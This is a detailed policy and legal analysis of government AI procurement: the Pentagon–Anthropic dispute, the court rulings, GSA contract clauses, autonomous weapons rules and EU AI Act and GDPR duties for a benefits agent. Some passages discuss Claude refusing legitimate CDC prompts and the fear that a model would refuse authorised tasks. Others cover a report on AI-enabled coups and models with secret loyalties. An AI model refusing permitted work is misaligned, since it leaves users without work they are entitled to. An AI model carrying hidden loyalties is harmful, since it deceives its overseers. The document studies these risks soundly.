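Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon later used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out the two uses now in dispute. While that policy was in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

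The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI services contract. By late February Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*.

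On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he didn't, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and exclude it from defence work, or it might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the AI service it offers to other agencies, and ended the agreement under which Anthropic had offered its products to all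 three branches of government for $1.

Negotiations nevertheless continued for several days. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of its designation the same day.

### What each side said it was protecting

The department's main argument was that officials answerable to the President, not a company, should decide how the military operates. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto.

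Michael also warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could make the military's systems unreliable by disabling Claude or changing its behaviour during an operation. He later told the California court that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If that account is accurate, the department was right to object, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

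Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that the department makes military decisions. He said that today's AI was not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person, though weapons that do so might one day be critical to national defence. He added that the department had declined an offer of joint research to improve reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

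Anthropic based the weapons restriction largely on a claim about reliability, which the department could test for itself. The surveillance restriction depended more on a political judgement that existing law permits too much surveillance. Anthropic also gave a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but better software would not have resolved its main objection.

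The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave little support to the department's fear of interference during an operation. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after deployment. Each new model needed its own security tests and approval before use. The department then put more weight on the possibility of Anthropic secretly changing a model's behaviour before delivering it. Tests could miss such a change, but that is true of any supplier's model, and the department conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than other opaque models.

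### Two designations, two results

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. The California case concerned a 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. She also found that the statute did not allow Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims and said the department could still choose another supplier.

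The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under a different procurement law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the financial harm to one company against a court interfering in how the department obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two to one.

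The majority said the result depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the model would refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but found that this designation did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

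The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the full court if necessary. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. As of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

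Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's reading could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That may be an exaggeration, since the department must still justify each designation. But the ruling does create a bad incentive, because a supplier that helps the buyer by listing its model's refusals in an agent system card may also be providing evidence for its own exclusion. A department that finds a refusal unacceptable can already protect itself by buying something else.

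### How a licence can override a usage policy

A usage policy is the part of a supplier's terms that lists what customers may not do with the product. It can forbid things the law allows. The policy for Claude Gov was purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the department used the model or technically prevent a forbidden use.

A contract can remove such a restriction by combining a licence to use the product for "any lawful Government purpose" with an order-of-precedence rule, which determines which document prevails when two conflict. If the policy forbids a use that the licence permits, the rule settles the conflict in favour of the licence. Both terms matter, because without the rule the parties could argue about which document counts, and a narrower licence might not conflict with the policy at all.

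This matters outside defence too. Suppose the supplier of the renewal agent's model forbids customers to end anyone's benefits without a human decision, and no applicable law requires one. The usage policy is then the claimant's only guarantee that a person will look at her case. An agency with both terms in its contract could let the agent end benefits by itself, and the supplier would have no contractual ground to object.

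GSA put both terms into the draft clause it published on 6 March, a week after the ban on Anthropic. The licence was irrevocable for the length of the contract. The clause overrode the policies and commercial agreements of the contractor and any company behind it. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring noted that this included terms of sale the government had previously accepted. The draft also barred the AI system from refusing to produce outputs because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", although this did not require the supplier to retrain the model.

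The exception for retraining meant that a supplier might have to switch off a separate filter that blocked certain requests but could leave in place a refusal that the model had learned in training, even though both may come from the same company policy. An official looking at a refused request could not easily tell whether the filter or the training had caused the refusal.

Officials had some reason to worry about refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A refusal that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public can obstruct a disease expert's work. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service, so solving this problem did not require a licence for every lawful purpose.

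The March draft would also have let the parties to an individual order agree to change the licence, so a supplier with enough bargaining power could have restored a restriction.

In June GSA narrowed the licence to the purposes and scope of work defined in the contract or order, as Crowell & Moring explain. PSC welcomed the change. If an order under that draft defined the renewal agent's work as preparing proposals for officers, the licence would not cover letting the agent end awards alone, regardless of the supplier's policy. This protection depends on how the agency describes the work, so a vaguer description would provide less of it.

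The final clause kept the precedence rule. When the clause applies, it overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, including click-through terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This is sensible for click-through terms, because one employee should not be able to bind a whole agency by clicking a button. Suppliers were still concerned in the autumn about a licence for any lawful government purpose. To avoid later disputes, each order should state whether the licence covers only the named work or every lawful use, and list any restriction that both sides intend to keep.

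A supplier's usage policy still applies in full to purchases that the clause doesn't cover, unless that contract says otherwise. Where the clause does apply, the policy can add rules that don't conflict with it, such as a ban on sharing accounts. The supplier can also use the policy to warn the buyer about uses it considers unsafe, and an agency that ignored the warning would find it harder to blame the supplier for the result. A supplier that considers a restriction essential can also decline to sell.

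### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version reissued in January 2023 appears to still be in force. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This is weaker than requiring a human to approve each strike. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some defensive systems, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt from those reviews. The deputy secretary can also waive them if there is an urgent military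 need.

The directive permits autonomous weapons, which explains much of the disagreement over "any lawful use". A fully autonomous weapon that passed the reviews would comply with the directive but break Anthropic's usage policy. The directive is also an internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

The directive mostly does not cover agents that plan or recommend. Suppose an agent reads intelligence reports, ranks twenty buildings for attack and drafts the orders, and an officer approves the list. The agent is not a weapon, and a person chose the targets. If the same ranking function were built into a weapon system, the directive would cover it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, in which the operator must keep control over the choice of targets. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not govern an agent that attacks computer networks.

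The law of war still applies to all of these. But the experiments described earlier give reason to worry that the officer with twenty buildings to review and little time may approve the list without finding the wrong one. A rule covering recommendations would need to specify what evidence the officer must see and how much time she must be given to check it.

### Should elected government set the limits?

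The best argument for leaving limits to the law is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the President and the public. It added that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The law also applies to every supplier, whereas a company's restriction stops applying when the buyer switches to a competitor.

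Legislatures act slowly. Members of both parties in Congress objected to the purchase of Americans' location records, but it was still legal when Amodei wrote. A defender of the government could fairly reply that a failure to ban something is also a democratic result, and that Anthropic should lobby like anyone else. This reply is convincing when the public knows about the practice, but much less so for a secret surveillance program, because most legislators and voters cannot object to something they have not heard of.

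"Lawful" also usually means lawful in the opinion of the agency's own lawyers, at least until a court rules. Robodebt ran for four years despite early legal advice against it. If an outside company had supplied the software under a licence for any lawful purpose, it would have had to prove the scheme unlawful before it could rely on the limit, which took the claimants years.

Elected government should still set most limits, because no other body can make them binding on everyone. Congress could write the directive's requirement of human judgement into law, extend it to agents that recommend targets, and require warrants for AI analysis of purchased data. Until it does, a promise to use AI only lawfully leaves the department largely free to decide on the two uses that Anthropic objected to.

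### Should suppliers set them by contract?

Suppliers know things about their products that buyers may not, and they can write a restriction in a week. Manufacturers of ordinary equipment also state its limits, such as a crane's maximum load. A warning that a model is not reliable enough for a particular use is similar if the supplier shares its test results and the buyer can check them.

A company's values are a weaker basis for limits on government. Anthropic's surveillance restriction might protect Americans' privacy, but another supplier could set restrictions that favour a political party or protect a commercial interest. Customers seldom have a say in such restrictions. A supplier can also change its policy, and if several competitors accept broader terms, the government can usually get the forbidden use from one of them.

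Enforcement is difficult too. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so its restriction depended on officials complying with it. The restriction still had some value, because a government lawyer or inspector who discovered a forbidden use could have cited a signed promise. But stronger enforcement would require a company to monitor classified work or keep a way to block it, and either would give the department a serious reason to distrust the product.

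For these reasons, suppliers should be able to propose limits and refuse a sale, but they should not approve individual operations. The parties can agree on any exceptions in advance. If the government finds the terms unacceptable, it should decline to buy, which Lin said the department was free to do. The threat of wider punishment would make these negotiations much less useful. Trade associations told her court that their members feared similar treatment, and a supplier with that fear may keep quiet about a limitation that the buyer needs to know about.

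### Should the agent refuse to break the law?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building legal limits into the agent itself. It argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Developers would train an agent to refuse illegal actions even when its user orders them. The proposal covers a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and would place legal duties directly on AI agents.

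Their main concern is what they call an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse because of conscience, professional training or fear of prison. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. If a government replaces these people with agents that obey every instruction, it loses a safeguard that lawmakers have long taken for granted when writing statutes.

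Earlier proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can now read and reason about ordinary legal text. A law-following renewal agent could therefore detect that an instruction to end awards without notice conflicts with the statute, even if nobody had programmed that rule.

On its face, this is compatible with the Pentagon's demand, since a licence for every lawful purpose does not cover an unlawful one. But it would not replace Anthropic's restrictions, because an agent that always followed the law would still analyse purchased location data if the law allowed it.

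Legal ambiguity is a serious problem for the proposal. Judges disagreed even about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic. An agent that refused whenever it saw a plausible legal objection would be useless to an army or a benefits office, and one that accepted every plausible justification would refuse almost nothing. Ten thousand copies of one model may also all make the same error when a rule is unclear, whereas ten thousand human officers would interpret it in many ways.

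Someone also has to choose how the agent interprets the law. If the supplier does this in training, the agent may again apply the supplier's own views, now presented as legal conclusions. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the department could reasonably fear something close to this. If the agency does it through instructions, the agent may accept whatever the agency's lawyers say, as an agent might have done during Robodebt. An agent could instead try to predict how a court would rule, but many questions about surveillance and war never reach a court.

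A more limited version seems workable. The agent would refuse only clearly illegal acts, such as falsifying a record or attacking a hospital it knows is treating patients and taking no part in the fighting. It would send doubtful cases to a lawyer outside the chain of command, follow the lawyer's written answer and record it in the audit log. An independent body could publish some of the test cases and keep others secret, so that neither the supplier nor the agency alone decided which acts count as clearly illegal. This would slow some decisions. For a weapon that has seconds to respond, lawyers would need to settle the legal questions before anyone switched it on.

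### Purchasing safeguards against a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers the most extreme misuse of AI, which is using it to seize power. Anyone attempting this has usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. The report argues that sufficiently capable AI could do their work, letting a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company seize power with very few human allies. It also warns of AI systems with secret loyalties, which are trained to serve a hidden person or group while appearing to work normally.

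Among its purchasing rules, the report recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Purchasing terms should require developers to build systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, to let independent groups test whether the systems do so, and to audit models for secret loyalties. Developers should include matching rules in their terms of service for government contracts.

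The Anthropic dispute shows how fragile that last safeguard could be. A precedence rule could override a ban on helping with a coup if the ban appeared only in the supplier's terms, and a would-be dictator would claim that the purpose was lawful. The ban would be safer if it were in the government's contract text and the model were trained to refuse such help, with the refusal tested by people who do not report to any official the ban might restrain.

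Buying from several providers also helps only if the providers and their systems differ in what they will refuse. If all the providers accept the same terms and all their systems will obey the same illegal order, switching between them gains a commander nothing and gives the public no protection. The department had other suppliers when it excluded Anthropic, so it did not become dependent on one company, but it lost the one that had publicly refused the broad terms. Buying several systems costs more and makes testing harder, which may be acceptable for weapons but excessive for office software.

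Orders given early in a coup are the hardest to interpret, because the person giving them may hold a genuine office and cite a genuine emergency law. An agent told to send troops to surround a legislature may lack the information to tell whether they would be protecting it or closing it. Refusing could also be disastrous if the emergency is real. For such orders, the contract could require two officials from different institutions to agree before the agent acts, much as some governments require more than one person to release a nuclear weapon.

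The executive branch would normally write and enforce these terms, even though some of them are meant to restrain it. Congress could reduce this weakness by putting the main safeguards into law, giving its own auditors access to the systems, and making military AI funding depend on what the auditors find.

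## European Union: human oversight duties, model contract clauses and the right to an explanation

The European Union has written some limits on public bodies' use of AI into law, so buyers and suppliers don't have to negotiate all of them. The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign suitable people to do so. The Act does not cover military or national security uses, so it would not have resolved a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

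These duties apply to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate matters such as their health or finances. A tool that only put scanned letters in date order might be exempt. The renewal agent almost certainly would not be, because it compares a claimant's medical evidence with the eligibility rules.

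### What the provider must build

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

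Each item applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The last item is the hardest to define for an agent. Stopping the renewal agent does not stop the 28-day periods its letters have started, so claimants would not be in a safe position. The agency should ask the provider for a control that also suspends those deadlines and gives staff a list of unfinished cases.

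Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, except that two people must normally verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. An agency could therefore comply with Article 14 while letting the renewal agent end awards by itself, provided an officer could watch it and intervene. Canada's Directive at Level III and Oklahoma's standard would both require a person to make or approve the decision to end an award.

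The duty on automation bias is also modest, because it concerns only awareness of the bias. The experiments described earlier suggest that officers can know about the bias and still approve wrong proposals.

A recital (an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret the Act) comes closer to what an agent needs. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". For the renewal agent, this could be a payment system that rejects its instructions.

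### What the public body must do

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an officer found forty stopped payments while her director was on leave, and only the director could suspend the agent, the agency would have trouble arguing that the officer had the required authority.

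The agency must monitor the agent. If the agency has reason to think that using the agent as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the national regulator. Serious incidents have their own reporting rules. The agency must also tell claimants that they are subject to a high-risk system, even if the system only assists an official. US federal rules include no such general duty.

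The agency bases its monitoring on the provider's instructions, so poor instructions can lead to poor monitoring. An officer who follows instructions to check average processing times every week could miss an overnight jump in terminations, so the agency should treat the instructions as a minimum.

Deployers must keep any logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for awards that last three years, so the agency should keep each log until the next renewal, or longer if the claimant can still appeal.

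*Article 27* of the EU AI Act also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe the process in which the body will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, who the system may affect and what harm it could do them. It must also cover human oversight and what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when circumstances change.

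Like the US assessment, this one produces no score. Article 27 does not require the body to publish the assessment or consult the people affected, nor does it give the regulator a power of approval before launch. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum, so authorities in member states may scrutinise a system more rigorously before deploying it. The paper contrasts this with the provider's duties, which are uniform across the EU so that products can move freely. On that reading, a national government could require its benefits agencies to publish their assessments but could not easily demand a different stop button from suppliers.

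### What applies before December 2027

Articles 14, 26 and 27 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring; a duty to develop staff's understanding of AI |
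| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including for systems that interact directly with people |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 26 and 27, for new systems with a listed high-risk use |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The August 2030 deadline could matter more to claimants than the December 2027 one. If the agency puts the renewal agent into service in November 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the agency and its supplier have until August 2030 to comply. A recital in the European Union's amending regulation extends this deadline to later copies of the same type and model, so the supplier could keep selling the unchanged agent to other agencies after December 2027.

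Agents rarely stay unchanged for that long. Replacing the underlying model would arguably be a significant change and so end the extra time. This rule protects claimants from untested changes, but it also gives an agency a reason to delay an update that fixes a known fault.

Public bodies still have duties in the meantime. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the Act's transparency rules kept their original date. If the renewal agent exchanges messages with claimants, its provider must design it to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty on staff training is now weaker. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the European Union no longer expects them to ensure a sufficient level.

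National administrative law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, still apply. The GDPR has restricted automated decisions since 2018 and is the claimant's strongest protection for now.

### The model contract clauses

A contract can impose many of the AI Act's duties before they take effect in law. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary. The Commission published them in March 2025 as working documents with no official status, and public bodies do not have to use them. An agency buying the renewal agent today should choose the full version, because the contract will probably still be in force when the high-risk rules take effect.

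The table shows what the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) include by default and what a buyer has to select.

| Subject | Default term | Optional term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Tools to monitor, override and stop the system | Specific measures listed in an annex |
| Logs | Supplier keeps the logs it controls and hands them over when the contract ends | Real-time access for the buyer |
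| Documentation | Technical documents and instructions, updated after each substantial modification | A right to make copies for internal use |
| Audit | Once a year or after a substantial modification | None |
| Explanation | Enough transparency for the buyer to interpret outputs | Help with explaining individual decisions, including access to source code and data |
| Public register | None | A right to publish the documentation |

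The audit terms are strong. The supplier must let auditors interview its staff and enter its premises, and the agency may publish the conclusions. The agency pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, but owes nothing if the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. A yearly audit is too infrequent for an agent, because the larger version of the renewal agent would propose 100 reductions or terminations a day, or about 25,000 in 250 working days. The agency can also request evidence of compliance at any time, and should do so whenever its own checks find an unusual pattern.

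The most useful terms for officers and claimants are optional. An agency that leaves the options blank to save time would have neither real-time access to logs nor the explanation clause. The officer might then be unable to see why payments stopped overnight, and the supplier might refuse to help her answer a claimant's questions.

The light version covers many of the same subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. The commentary, quoted in the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, recommends this version for systems that are not high-risk but could still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A benefits agency might use it for an agent that answers general questions about opening hours and application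 forms.

The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticised the 2023 light version of the clauses for omitting audit and register terms by default. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he calls the 2025 update "really minor" and says the commentary does little to explain how the clauses fit into the rest of a contract. That fit is important for agents. The high-risk clauses do not establish whether they prevail over the supplier's own terms of service, and they do not expressly extend the supplier's obligations to the company that makes the model, so the agency has to add terms covering both.

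### Terms that fit an agent and terms that assume a fixed purpose

Several of the high-risk clauses suit AI agents well. The supplier must consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse arising from interaction with other AI systems. On request, the supplier must test the system in the buyer's environment, where testers could discover, for example, that a "no reply" entry automatically suspends a payment. The technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside software and which third-party models it uses.

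Other terms depend on an "Intended Purpose" that the buyer writes down in advance. The supplier assesses risks, sets test thresholds and designs the logs for that purpose. This works for a scoring model that produces one number for one decision. But an agent can use the same tools for many purposes, and the agency may give it new tools after delivery.

A vague description of the agent's purpose would weaken the protection, as with the scope of a GSA licence. If the contract limits the agent to drafting letters and proposing outcomes, giving it power over payments would change its purpose. That change could count as a substantial modification, which would require updated documents and give the agency a right to a new audit. The agency should list every permitted action in the description. It should also correct a drafting error: the definition refers to Annex B for the purpose, but the space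 for describing it is in Annex A.

The trigger for a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the requirements) is also too narrow for agents. The European Commission requires one when "the Supplier" substantially modifies the system. If the model maker updates a hosted model, or the agency's own staff connect a new database, the integrator could argue that it modified nothing. A better clause would require a new assessment after any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions, whoever makes it.

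### SCHUFA and the score behind a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.

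In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decision, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know.

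The ruling applies most directly when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. For example, a tax office might rate claimants' risk of fraud, and a benefits agency might suspend payments to almost everyone with a high rating. The tax office could then be making automated decisions even though it stopped no payments itself.

### When an officer confirms the agent's proposals

*SCHUFA* is less certain to cover the renewal agent when an officer in the same agency confirms its proposals. The agency could say that the officer's signature makes the decision human, and that the case involved two separate organisations. No comparable gap arises here, because the agency both makes the decision and has the right to ask its supplier how the agent works. If every proposal that influenced an official counted as an automated decision, the word "solely" would mean very little.

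The claimant could reply that the Court examined what determined the outcome in practice, and that an agency should not be able to avoid Article 22 by adding a human signature. Her position is supported by guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, which require more than token human involvement. The person involved must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

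The claimant seems to have the better argument if officers approve proposals by reflex, and the agency does if they examine the evidence. The logs can help to show which they did. Suppose officers confirmed 990 of 1,000 proposed terminations. If they took about a minute on each and seldom opened the medical evidence, a court could reasonably find that the agent had decided the cases. If they read every file and caught 45 of 50 errors planted to test them, the same confirmation rate would suggest that the agent was usually right.

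*SCHUFA* also gives lawyers a reason to look at earlier steps. If officers read the file but end the award almost every time it contains a "no reply" entry, that entry would have much the same role as the credit score. To decide independently, an officer would need to check where the agent sent the letter.

If Article 22 applies, the benefits agency will usually need a law that authorises automated decisions. Consent is a poor basis because a claimant who depends on the money is hardly free to refuse. The agent also uses medical records, so the law must meet stricter conditions for health data, including a substantial public interest. Germany's social security code allows automated decisions if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Two addresses in a claimant's file would be a good reason for an official to handle it.

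### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a useful explanation and a trade secret

When a decision falls under Article 22, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court explained what this requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She spent years trying to learn why the assessment had reached that result.

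The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company could show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

For the renewal agent, neither thousands of lines from the audit log nor a copy of its instructions would pass this test. A better explanation would be that the agent asked the claimant for a medical certificate on 3 March, wrote to her previous address, recorded no reply on 31 March, and proposed ending her award for that reason. The claimant would also learn that the agent would probably have proposed renewal if the certificate had been in the file.

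To support that last statement, the agency could rerun the case with the certificate included. Because results can vary, staff might run it twenty times, using the model version that handled her case. If the agent proposed renewal in nineteen of those runs, the missing certificate probably made the difference.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation should rest on the log and the repeated runs, not on the agent's own account.

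Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret, but the Court rejected such an automatic rule. A company that claims protection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case and decides how much the person may see.

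Suppliers have a fair reason to want some secrecy. If the renewal agent used particular patterns to detect forged medical letters, publishing them would help forgers. Letting a regulator examine the material in confidence protects the claimant without making the details public. But the review takes time, and her payment may be stopped until the regulator decides.

The agency can avoid many of these disputes, because case facts such as the address on a letter and the date it was sent are not the supplier's secrets. It should make sure that it can disclose such facts without asking the supplier. The optional explanation clause in the European Commission's high-risk version gives the agency a right to share the information needed to explain an output to the person affected. The clause also covers source code, although a large model maker is unlikely to agree to that and a claimant would rarely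 find the code useful.

### Article 86 and decisions that people really make

If an officer carefully reads the whole file and makes the decision herself, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and the claimant may lose the specific right to an explanation that the Court described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers much of this gap. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an officer was involved. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR.

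It is uncertain whether the claimant can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus postponed most of the chapter on high-risk systems, including the rule that determines which systems are high-risk. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026. An agency could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so the right does not yet cover any system. The claimant could answer that legislators chose which sections to postpone and did not include Article 86. The agency's reading seems somewhat stronger, but the agency has no good reason to wait for a court to decide. It already needs to know how the agent contributed to each decision, and can give claimants the explanation voluntarily.

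### Does the AI Act fit agents?

The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, since it covers systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". The high-risk list is based on use, so a benefits agency cannot avoid the rules by replacing a scoring model with an agent. In *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), a report for the non-profit The Future Society, Oueslati and Staes-Polet argue that the Act covers agents, although its drafters did not have them in mind. They propose that model makers build the basic controls, system providers adapt them to particular uses, and deployers apply them in operation.

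The main objection is that the Act relies heavily on a purpose the provider defines before sale. A general office agent may have no high-risk purpose when a benefits agency buys it. If the agency then gives the agent access to case files and tells it to assess renewals, the agency has changed the agent's purpose and can become its provider under Article 25. The agency would then have to design the oversight tools, test the system and prepare the technical documentation, which few benefits offices could do alone.

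The European Union strengthened Article 25 in the Omnibus to help agencies that take on a provider's duties by turning a product into a high-risk system. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. Those disclosures would resemble a legally required agent system card. But the original provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence to that effect in its terms could leave the agency with a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to perform them. The agency should check the terms for such a sentence before it connects an office agent to any claimant's file.

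Another objection is that Article 14 is largely about outputs, whereas an agent can do harm in an earlier step. The Act does also require that overseers be able to monitor the system's operation and intervene in it, but it lets the provider decide which steps an officer will see.

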